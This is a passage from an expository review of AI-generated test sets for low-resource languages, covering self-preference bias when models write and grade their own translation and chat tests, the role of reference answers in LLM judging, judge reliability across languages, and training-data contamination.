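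The grades rank the models on each text, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows the average ranks over the four languages. Without ties, the three models' ranks would average 2, so the lower averages here mean that ties were common and tied models shared the better rank.

| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
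| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model comes first on its own test. To measure the bias, Xu and colleagues take a model's rank on its own test and subtract its mean rank on the tests of its two peers. If $r_j(m)$ is the average rank of model $m$ on model $j$'s test, and $j$ and $k$ are the peers, then

$$\text{bias}(m) = r_m(m) - \frac{r_j(m) + r_k(m)}{2}$$

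GPT-4.1's bias is 1.222 minus the mean of 1.525 and 1.506, or about −0.29. Gemini's is −0.26 and Claude's is −0.55. A negative value means the model does better on its own test, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' measure an advantage is positive. Each model both wrote and graded its test, so these figures combine the self-bias from both roles.

Averaged over the three models, the bias was −0.47 in Bemba, −0.45 in Luo, −0.37 in Aymara and −0.19 in Kurdish, which has the most text of the four. Gemini showed no bias in Kurdish.

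The measure has a weakness, because the peers' tests are biased too. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, but C always ranks itself first on its own test. On the tests by A and B, every model has an average rank of 2. On C's test, A and B average 2.5. A's measured bias is then 2 minus the mean of 2 and 2.5, or −0.25, although its own test is fair. B gets the same score, so a single self-favouring model can make all three look biased.

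Comparing the models in pairs, with the third model's test as the standard, largely avoids this problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude are almost level on Gemini's test, but GPT-4.1 leads by 0.56 on its own test and Claude leads by 0.38 on its own. In the other two pairs, each model also does better against the other on its own test than on the third model's. The difference is smallest for Gemini against Claude, where Gemini leads by 0.27 on GPT-4.1's test and by 0.34 on its own. Each model's test therefore seems to favour that model, though Gemini's does so least.

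When any two of the models are compared on the third model's test, Gemini beats both of the others and GPT-4.1 beats Claude. Gemini's first place on its own test agrees with that order, but Claude's first place on its own test seems undeserved, since Claude comes last in this comparison. A developer who relied on Claude's test would choose Claude instead of Gemini.

### Writing and grading separately

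To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a program trained to estimate translation quality without a reference. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of 200 sentences per language from FLORES-200, a human-made collection. The table gives the average bias for translation into English.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
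|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models had a fairly small advantage when they only wrote the test, and a significantly larger one when they also graded it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the effects of writing and grading compound.

Only Claude's results clearly support that conclusion. If the effects added up, the combined bias would be −0.43 for Gemini, −0.68 for GPT-4.1 and −0.40 for Claude. Claude's measured bias is larger than that, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 had less bias when they filled both roles than when they only graded. This may be because the grading experiment used different texts, which is why Xu and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the other two. The results show that replacing the grader helps, but not how much of the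 combined bias comes from each role.

MetricX-QE also has limitations. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) note in *M-GATE* that automatic translation metrics follow human judgement imperfectly, particularly in low-resource languages. MetricX-QE and Gemini both come from Google, so the metric could favour Gemini, but there is no obvious sign of this, since Gemini gained less from writing than GPT-4.1 did.

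### Texts that the model can translate

The prompt asks the model for a text in the low-resource language and an English reference translation in the same reply. Xu and colleagues argue that this steers the model away from text it can't translate. A topic for which it lacks the Bemba words, or an idiom it couldn't put into English, never appears in the test and so can't lower its score.

They checked this by asking for the text alone and comparing the translation scores. These are MetricX error scores, so lower is better.

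| Language and prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba, text only | 8.49 | 5.33 | 4.07 |
| Bemba, text and translation | 2.73 | 4.76 | 3.89 |
| Aymara, text only | 12.9 | 10.4 | 8.29 |
| Aymara, text and translation | 7.54 | 9.60 | 8.13 |

Scores improved in every case when the model also had to supply a translation, perhaps mainly because this requirement stopped the models from producing broken text, which any translator would find difficult. Many of Gemini's texts broke down into endless repetition, a few of GPT-4.1's did, and none of Claude's did. The improvements follow the same order, from very large for Gemini to almost nothing for Claude. Alternatively, the requirement may have steered each model towards texts that suit its own strengths. Scores for the rivals' translations of the same texts would help to settle this, because only steering should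 help a model more than its rivals.

Leaving out the reference translation did not remove the bias. In Bemba, the average bias from writing and grading was −0.51 when the models wrote only the text and −0.47 when they also wrote the translation. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for the main cause in the texts.

### Repetition and a recognisable style

If each model has its own narrow way of writing Bemba, its texts should resemble one another more than they resemble the texts of other models. To test this, Xu and colleagues used chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share, from 0 to 100. For a text $s$ by one model, they calculated its chrF score with every text by model $B$, kept the $K$ highest scores and averaged them:

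$$\text{chrF@}K(s, B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{chrF}_i(s, B)$$

Here $\text{chrF}_i$ is the $i$-th highest score, and $K$ was 5. They then averaged the result over all of a model's texts. When both sets of texts come from the same model, the calculation leaves out each text's match with itself. The next table compares texts the models wrote in Bemba with texts they wrote in English for translation into Bemba. Each "other models" score is the average for the other two models.

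| Writer | Bemba, own texts | Bemba, other models | English, own texts | English, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8 | 32.4 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 34.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 38.6 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 36.6 |

In Bemba, each model's texts are 2.4 to 5.8 chrF points closer to its own texts on other topics than to other models' texts. In English, the gap is only 0.2 to 2.6 points. The similarity among a model's own texts is about the same in both languages, although chrF scores from different languages aren't strictly comparable. The clearer difference is that different models' texts resemble one another more in English than in Bemba.

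A second measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "To be or not to be" has six words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. All three models had lower ratios than the human texts in FLORES-200, and Claude had the highest of the three. The comparison with people may be a little unfair, because longer texts repeat more words and FLORES-200 consists of single sentences.

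Differences between the models are more informative. Xu and colleagues express them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Between pairs of models, *d* was 0.08 to 0.19 for English texts and 0.66 to 1.49 for the low-resource languages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Xu and colleagues called a text degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. Of the 400 texts that each model wrote in Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's were degenerate. In one example, Gemini began an Aymara text about mobile phones, then repeated the word *lurawinak* dozens of times. When Gemini translated this text, it left out the repetition and ended with a normal phrase about "various other activities".

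Xu and colleagues treat such repairs as a direct cause of the bias, since a model that removes the repetition from its own degenerate text will outscore rivals that reproduce it. But repairs were rare. Judging from their percentages, Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 degenerate texts, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. A difference of four to seven texts out of 400 can explain very little of Gemini's advantage. GPT-4.1 had only 23 degenerate texts, and in Aymara it repaired fewer of its own than either rival did.

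Each model's distinctive style is a more plausible explanation. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts stand out most from the others (by 5.8 points), followed by Gemini's (3.4) and Claude's (2.4). The bias from writing alone has the same order, as we would expect if style were the cause, but with three models this could easily be a coincidence. The combined bias doesn't follow this order. Claude had by far the largest, even though its texts were the most varied and the least distinctive, so its advantage must come mostly from how it graded. When Xu and colleagues selected each model's least repetitive texts, the combined bias fell clearly only for Gemini.

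### The contrast with English texts

Reversing the direction of translation tests this explanation. When the models wrote texts in English, in which they are fluent, and translated them into Bemba and Aymara, the bias almost disappeared. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, whereas Claude's bias was −0.62 when translating out of each of these languages. Because the languages are the same in both directions, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the source texts, which were varied in English and repetitive in Bemba and Aymara.

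But the grading experiment suggests another cause. People had produced the texts in both directions, so no model's repetitive style could have affected the results, yet the bias still depended on the direction. It was about −0.30 for Gemini and Claude when they graded translations into English, and between −0.11 and 0.10 for the three models when they graded translations out of English. Reversing the direction changes the language of both the source and the translations the judge compares. A judge may recognise and prefer its own style in English but barely be able to tell a good Bemba translation from a bad one. If so, the low bias for translations out of English partly reflects grades that are a poor measure of quality.

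Translations between well-resourced languages leave little room for bias to appear. When the models wrote Chinese texts and translated them into English, each scored itself highest, but by tiny margins. Gemini gave itself 6.000 out of 6 and both rivals 5.998. GPT-4.1 gave itself 5.987 and the others at least 5.980. Claude was stricter, with 5.63 for itself, 5.58 for Gemini and 5.54 for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues left such pairs out of the main experiment because they leave so little room for bias. A harder Chinese test might reveal a larger advantage, just as Yuan and colleagues found a considerable one in difficult English mathematics.

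### Chat questions

Xu and colleagues also had the models write questions for a chatbot, answer them and grade the answers. This is closer to the tests in Faroese and Icelandic, although the questions had no stored answers. Many couldn't have had one, such as an English riddle in verse about the fortunes of the City of London and a Bemba question about fashion design in Zambia.

In English and Korean, the average bias was 0.025 for Gemini and −0.017 for Claude, so neither showed meaningful self-bias. In Bemba and Aymara, it was −0.301 for Gemini and −0.125 for Claude. These results look like good support for the idea that the advantage grows as the model's command of the language weakens.

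GPT-4.1 doesn't fit the pattern, because its bias was about the same in English (−0.21), Korean (−0.21) and Bemba (−0.22). Its advantage had little to do with how well it handled the language. Since one of the three models is an exception, it would be wrong to assume that a test in a well-resourced language is free of this bias, or that any particular model will be more biased in a low-resource one.

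### What the experiment can't settle

The formula compares each model's judgments with those of the two others, and uses no human ranking of the same translations. If Gemini really did translate its own Bemba texts best, and the other two models were poor judges of Bemba, the formula would count Gemini's deserved lead as bias. Xu and colleagues mention that people had ranked these three models in a 2025 translation competition, but their measure doesn't use those rankings. A few bilingual Bemba speakers could have shown how much of each model's lead was deserved by comparing the translations of a sample without knowing which model produced them.

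In Bemba, Xu and colleagues resampled the 200 texts 10,000 times and found that the ranges for the rank a model gave itself and the ranks it gave the others did not overlap. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which texts were chosen. But it still rests on three models, all from large American companies, and adding more texts would not solve that problem.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to questions with reference answers. A reading comprehension test such as FoQA has no grading bias because a program scores it, and basing the questions on different articles should reduce repetition. The effect of writing the test remains, but it was smaller than the effect of grading for all three models. However, grading in the translation experiment used no reference answers, so the result doesn't include the effect of wrong ones, which Yuan and colleagues found to be the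 largest cause of self-bias in English. If the same model wrote a test in Bemba, wrote its free-form reference answers and graded the replies, all of these effects could be present.

The choice of generator matters less when the generator isn't one of the tested models. Xu and colleagues had each of their three models use its own Bemba test to rank three weaker open models. All three tests ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Average ranks differed by at most 0.05 across tests for Gemma and Mistral, but GPT-4.1's test placed Qwen about a quarter of a rank lower than the other two did. This is encouraging for teams that want to choose an open model, though the same ranking was easy to reach because the three models differed so much in quality. In early trials, these open models failed to write usable tests in the low-resource languages, so a team that can't use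 a proprietary generator may not be able to compare open models this way.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with the models of 2026, but several studies are relevant to parts of it. If weak command of a language causes the advantage, the advantage should shrink as models improve. In some languages they have improved a lot. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asia, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematical reasoning, and 86.5 and 86.1 on science. Burkert and colleagues, who tested more than 50 models in 30 languages, also found that the loss of translation quality in low-resource languages is shrinking with successive releases.

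Progress has been slower in the kinds of languages that Xu and colleagues studied. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 with well-resourced languages and 75.4 with African and South American ones, where the next-best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored only 43.7. Most models would therefore probably still write poor Bemba or Aymara, although these scores measure translation rather than free writing.

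Newer evidence on how writing a test affects a model's own ranking comes from *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations and wasn't designed for low-resource languages. *RankJudge* used GPT-5.5 to write one version of the test and Claude Opus 4.7 to write another from the same documents. The rank correlation between the two versions' rankings of the judges was 0.917 with these two models included and 0.979 without them. As in the experiment with open models, the choice of which model wrote the test mainly affected the rankings of the models that wrote it.

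Other tests show no such advantage. For *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), Kimi 2.5 Thinking wrote up patient records from structured data, and GPT 5.3 then wrote them up again. Every model was worse at retrieving information from the second version, but Kimi models' scores did not fall more than the others'. The generator controlled only the wording, which was also a minor source of bias in Yuan and colleagues' English tests. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote scenarios about conflicting social duties and had no advantage over Gemini models on them. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage from writing the test in the translation experiment, which suggests that the task or the language matters considerably.

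There is more recent work on grading, but little of it covers small languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that use models as judges in several languages. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight of those papers, and six of the eight focused mainly on South Asia.

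*FiRE* (2026) provides the human comparison that Xu and colleagues lack. It found that when judging English-to-Chinese and Russian-to-Chinese translations, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B chose those from their own model series more often than human annotators did. Bias in grading therefore isn't confined to low-resource languages. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that GPT-4o also unduly favored text with the traits of machine translation, slightly in well-resourced languages and much more strongly in low-resource ones.

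*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports that in all 12 versions of a low-resource translation system, the judge inside the system rated the output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. This gap could reflect a large self-preference, but one judge may simply be more lenient than the other. Without human ratings, we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, is the nearest thing to a replication. Zouhar also worked on the earlier study, and this one again compares a model's rank under its own grading with its rank under other judges. People wrote the examples, so it covers only grading. Self-preference was considerable when the judges gave general quality scores and much smaller when they checked a translation against rules a person had written for that example. Zouhar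 and colleagues point out that, without such rules, a judge may miss an error for the same reason it made the error as a translator. Burkert and colleagues found only slight self-preference, mostly in one of their three judges. Their judges compared an English text with a version that had been translated into another language and back, so they never had to read the low-resource language.

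## Can a model fairly grade answers against its own reference answers?

In Xu and colleagues' translation experiments, models gained more from grading a test than from writing it, but the judges had no reference answers. A correct reference answer makes a judge much more accurate, but one the judge wrote itself helps far less because it is most likely to be wrong on the questions where the judge most needs help.

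### Self-preference and deserved preference

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a rival answers 60 correctly. A fair judge would put the model 20 points ahead, even if the judge is that same model. If the model gives itself 85 and the rival 60, 20 points of its 25-point lead reflect better answers and the other 5 are self-preference. If it gives itself 85 and the rival 65, both scores are 5 points too high, but the lead is still 20 points, so there is no self-preference.

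Early studies often couldn't separate these cases. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, compared the scores models gave their own text with the scores they gave other models' text. Models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, which suggests that recognition might cause the preference. But as Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues point out in *Play Favorites* (2025), this kind of comparison can make better writing look like bias.

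Self-preference may also arise without a model recognising its own text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, contrast the recognition account with a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, which attributes self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On this explanation, judges give higher scores to text they predict well, which usually includes their own. If this is the cause, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, and a judge may also favour text from a related model with a similar style.

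### Comparing answers of equal quality

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to separate bias from quality. Nine models replied to 596 prompts, and both people and the nine models rated the replies for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. In simplified form, the method assumes that judge $j$ gives a reply the score

$$\tilde{S} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,o$$

$S$ is the human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. $o$ is 1 if the judge wrote the reply and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the judge's self-preference. Suppose $\delta_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and people score two replies 0.5 each. The judge then gives 0.40 to another model's reply and 0.65 to its own.

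The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own replies, and did so more strongly when rating logical correctness, the criterion closest to marking a test. Llama 3 8B rated its own replies too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

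The human ratings are a weak point. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, and agreement beyond chance was low (average Krippendorff's alpha 0.28). If a judge noticed real differences that the raters missed, the method would count them as bias. But the results were similar when the team replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score replies by 20 other models to 100 questions. They then paired replies whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models chose the better reply in pairs that included one of its own, seeing each pair in both orders. The measure of bias is how often the model chose its own reply both times, minus how often it chose a given reply both times when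 other models had written both replies.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own reply in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, so its bias was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured those of other models, and three had a bias close to zero. A bias near zero doesn't always mean the model is fair. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own reply in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%, so its verdicts almost always changed with the order of the replies.

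The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. It includes each pair of rival replies in both orders, so it mainly reflects how consistent the judge is. A model that gives long replies higher scores and also writes long replies would still appear to favour itself. A preference for length may be harmless in some tasks, but it would distort the scores of a test meant to measure knowledge.

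Chae and colleagues tested whether models favor their own selections when no writing is involved. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 one-sentence story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than those of the other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the team accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, models' average advantage for their own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the team left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

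This is good evidence that simple comparisons overstate self-preference. It is weaker evidence about written answers, because the experiment removed differences in wording, which a judge might recognise or find predictable. Chae and colleagues also found that describing a selection to the judge as "your own selection" instead of another language model's raised the selection's scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, whether or not the label was true. A team can easily avoid this effect by not telling the judge who wrote an answer.

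Some apparent self-preference may also be confusion. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of it to judges being unsure about hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong will often misjudge other answers to it too, so it may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one without favouring itself. This distinction matters less for a test, because a wrong answer earns points either way.

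### How reference answers change the verdict

A judge that doesn't know the answer can be given a reference answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers, and reports that models could correctly judge questions they had got wrong themselves. The study attributes this to the reference answers. But measuring how much the references reduced bias would require comparing the same judges with and without them.

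Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues made that comparison in *No Free Labels* (2025). Finance professionals wrote 160 questions in English with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test, with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of these answers were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning, and corrected them by hand. Six models answered the questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 replies as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the replies with no reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with the human one.

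Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two graders who each mark half of the replies correct at random will agree on about half of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The table shows kappa separately for questions the judge answered correctly and those it got wrong.

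| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own | Right: human | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

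On questions that the judges had themselves answered wrong, their verdicts were not much better than chance, and writing their own reference answers barely helped. Llama and Qwen improved a little, but within the margins of error. Human references helped far more. With them, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without any.

The judges also marked wrong replies as correct more often when the replies were their own. This gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or one they had written, and human references narrowed it. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that giving a judge its own references makes self-preference worse than giving it no references.

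Human references help mostly because they are correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its own answers, checked by people, as references gave the five judges an average kappa of 0.61. Human-written references gave 0.69, no reference 0.46, and references with deliberate errors 0.21. So a team that lacks the resources to write its own reference answers may do nearly as well by checking a model's, although this result doesn't cover questions the model can't answer.

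These judges date from 2024, but more recent studies also find that references strongly affect verdicts. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that those without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and these changes generally matched human judgments.

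A reference answer is less helpful if a question has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking 500 pairs reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) of 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge. Part of this gain is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to match. When the judge checked summaries, a model summary led it to flag correct sentences as errors, though this effect was barely distinguishable from chance. Grading against a reference therefore suits the questions with short factual answers in FoQA and WikiQA-IS much better than open questions about, say, fashion design in Zambia.

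### A judge that repeats its own mistake

Suppose a model gives 1918, the year Iceland became a sovereign state, as the year the University of Iceland opened. The correct year is 1911. If the model grades the reply "1911" without a reference answer, it marks the reply wrong. If it first writes a reference answer, it writes "1918" and marks the reply wrong because the two don't match. The second verdict looks better supported, but both come from the same error. A person who wrote "1911" as the reference answer would have given the model information it lacked.

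The judge is also unlikely to detect such a mistake when it grades. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four English question sets with wrong ones. The judges were supposed to mark a reply as correct if it matched the reference, even if the reference was false. On science questions, GPT-4o followed this rule 98.5% of the time with the original references but only 49.8% of the time with wrong ones taken from other questions. It often rejected replies that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's rate fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

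Lee and colleagues then took questions on which a judge disagreed with the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's own answer. This time the judge's accuracy barely changed. So GPT-4o may reject a reference that contains someone else's mistake, but it is unlikely to reject one that contains a mistake it shares. A judge that follows references more closely, such as GPT-5, would carry both kinds of mistake into its grades.

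Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced this problem somewhat for GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped when the wrong reference was plausible, but on the science questions it made the judge even more likely to ignore an implausible one. It isn't clear that a test maker should want a judge that always follows the reference. If many of the reference answers are wrong, a judge that sometimes ignores them may give more accurate scores, but nobody could tell from the scores when it had ignored them.

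Wrong reference answers favour the model that wrote them even when a program does the scoring, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Using that model as the judge doesn't correct the errors, and the model may also score its own replies too generously.

### GPT-4o as a judge of Icelandic answers

WikiQA-IS avoids the most circular form of this grading, because a native speaker corrected GPT-4-turbo's reference answers before the related GPT-4o used them to grade. To check GPT-4o as a judge, Arnardóttir and colleagues had human annotators rate 100 replies from GPT-4o and 100 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as poor, fair or excellent, under the same instructions as the judge. Three annotators rated GPT-4o's replies and two rated Claude's. Agreement between the judge and individual annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 on GPT-4o's replies and from 0.75 to 0.82 on Claude's.

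The judge agreed with 273 of the annotators' 300 combined ratings of GPT-4o's replies, or 91%. Given how often the judge and the annotators used each grade, they would have agreed on about 37% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.86. The same calculation for Claude gives 0.79.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of a disagreement, so the higher agreement on GPT-4o's replies doesn't establish self-preference. Arnardóttir and colleagues published counts that show the direction. In the table, poor is scored as 0, fair as 50 and excellent as 100.

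| Replies by | Same grade | Judge stricter | Judge more generous | Judge's average | Annotators' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 273 | 24 | 3 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 174 | 17 | 9 | 49.5 | 51.3 |

GPT-4o graded both models' replies more strictly than the annotators did, and the gap was slightly larger for its own replies. A sample of 100 replies from each model is too small to show that GPT-4o graded its own more harshly, but the results give no evidence that it favoured them. When the annotators gave the higher grade, the reply was nearly always at least partly correct but contained extra information, which GPT-4o penalised more heavily. Using it as the judge may therefore disadvantage models that write long answers.

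The judge rated answers higher than the annotators did in only a few cases. In about five of the ten cases where it gave a "fair" and a person gave a "poor", the reply was factually correct, but the annotator couldn't have confirmed this from the reference answer. The instructions told the judge to disregard information beyond the reference, yet it apparently used its own knowledge. Arnardóttir and colleagues suspect a slight bias towards answers that agree with information GPT-4o already has. They consider the effect limited because the judge never gave such replies an "excellent" unless they also matched the reference in meaning.

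In these cases GPT-4o happened to be right. If it had learned something false about Icelandic history, it might give partial credit to replies that repeated the error, and other OpenAI models would be most likely to benefit. The check can't measure this risk well, because the annotators also graded against the reference answers. Their agreement with the judge shows that both applied the references in much the same way, but not that the references were right.

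### Judges in other languages

GPT-4o's close agreement with the annotators suggests that it can grade short Icelandic answers well. Estonian seems similar, since the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings agreed closely with those of human graders. Neither result is a good guide to how well a model would grade answers in Luo or Kanuri.

Results from Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers, are less encouraging. *VākQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions in spoken Telugu, found that smaller open models often failed to recognise when two answers meant the same thing. Test makers use a judge instead of exact match to recognise such answers. Gemini did better, but it was too lenient with poor answers and too strict with good ones. Errors like these would make a test understate the difference between weak and strong models, even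 if it ranked them correctly.

Telugu also stood out on a much simpler task. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma-4-31B labelled whether a reply refused a request, and a native speaker of each language checked 320 of its labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.85 in Tamil to 0.91 in Hindi among the other Indic languages, but was only 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the low figure may come from a few difficult cases rather than a general weakness in the language. The native speakers also saw the model's label before checking it, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

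A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. *BabelJudge* (2026) had a judge compare pairs of replies and then swapped their order. In Swahili, the judge reached the same verdict both times in only 48% of pairs. Its accuracy was 66%, compared with 83.5% in Hindi. In Hindi, though, padding a reply with redundant text misled the judge 25% of the time, compared with 7.5% in English. Grading one reply at a time against a reference answer removes the effect of order, but not necessarily the preference for longer replies.

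Judges can also be too harsh. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) used human checks to estimate what a judge's scores should have been. The judge's scores were about 14 points too low in Indonesian, 19 in Korean and 12 in Bengali, but only 2 in Arabic. The amount of digital text in each language doesn't explain these differences, since Korean has far more than Bengali but its scores were further off. The judge had to decide whether translated conversations achieved their purpose, which is a different task from marking factual answers.

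So a team can't assume that a judge will make the same errors in a new language as it did in English, or even err in the same direction. The team could have people grade a sample of the tested model's answers in that language and use those grades to correct the judge's scores. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no such correction can reduce the number of human-graded answers needed by more than half.

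## Have the tested models already seen the material?

A test with correct reference answers and an accurate judge can still give misleading scores if a tested model's training data included the test or something close to it. This can happen in four ways, and the harm depends partly on whether the model receives the source text with the question.

| What happened | Closed-book test | Reading test |
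|---|---|---|
| The tested model's training data included the source document | Often no harm, because the test measures knowledge | The model may answer from memory without reading |
| The generator repeated a question from an older test | The tested model may remember the answer | The same, though the answer is also in the text |
| A developer trained the tested model on the finished test | The score partly measures memory of the test | The score partly measures memory of the test |
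| A developer trained the tested model on the generator's output | The model may have learned the generator's mistakes | The model may find the generator's wording easier |

### Familiar articles and familiar questions

FoQA, MultiWikiQA and nearly all of WikiQA-IS draw on Wikipedia, which developers routinely use as training data. MultiWikiQA uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, so a model with more recent training data may have seen every article in the set. A simple check for a reading test is to ask the questions without the articles. If a model still answers 30% of them correctly, those questions are poor evidence of how well it reads the language, even if it learned some of the facts from Danish or English text.

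A closed-book test of culture may be meant to measure whether a model knows the source material. Icelanders who know the plot of a saga have usually read it or heard it told, and that is a legitimate way to know it. Details that appear in only one article, such as the number of sheep on a particular farm in 1890, are a harder case. A model can know such a detail only by having memorised the article, so a test full of these questions measures memory of Icelandic Wikipedia more than knowledge of Iceland.

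Generators have also been trained on many older tests. Given a Faroese article about the weather, a model might produce a Faroese version of SQuAD's "What causes precipitation to fall?", and other models have probably seen the original too. There seems to be no good estimate of how often this happens. It should be rare when the source is an article about a Faroese village, and more common when the generator writes without a source text, as in STELLAR-E.

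### Tests that end up in training data

Once a test is public, developers may train on it without meaning to. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) checked seven popular models on seven multilingual tests and found signs of contamination in almost every combination. It measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to the test items in their published order than in a shuffled one. A model that wasn't trained on the test file should show no such difference, so a clear difference suggests that the file was in its training data.

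A negative result on this check is much less informative. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two models on three English tests, one test at a time. The check detected the contamination in only two of the six cases, although the models' scores had risen above 90%.

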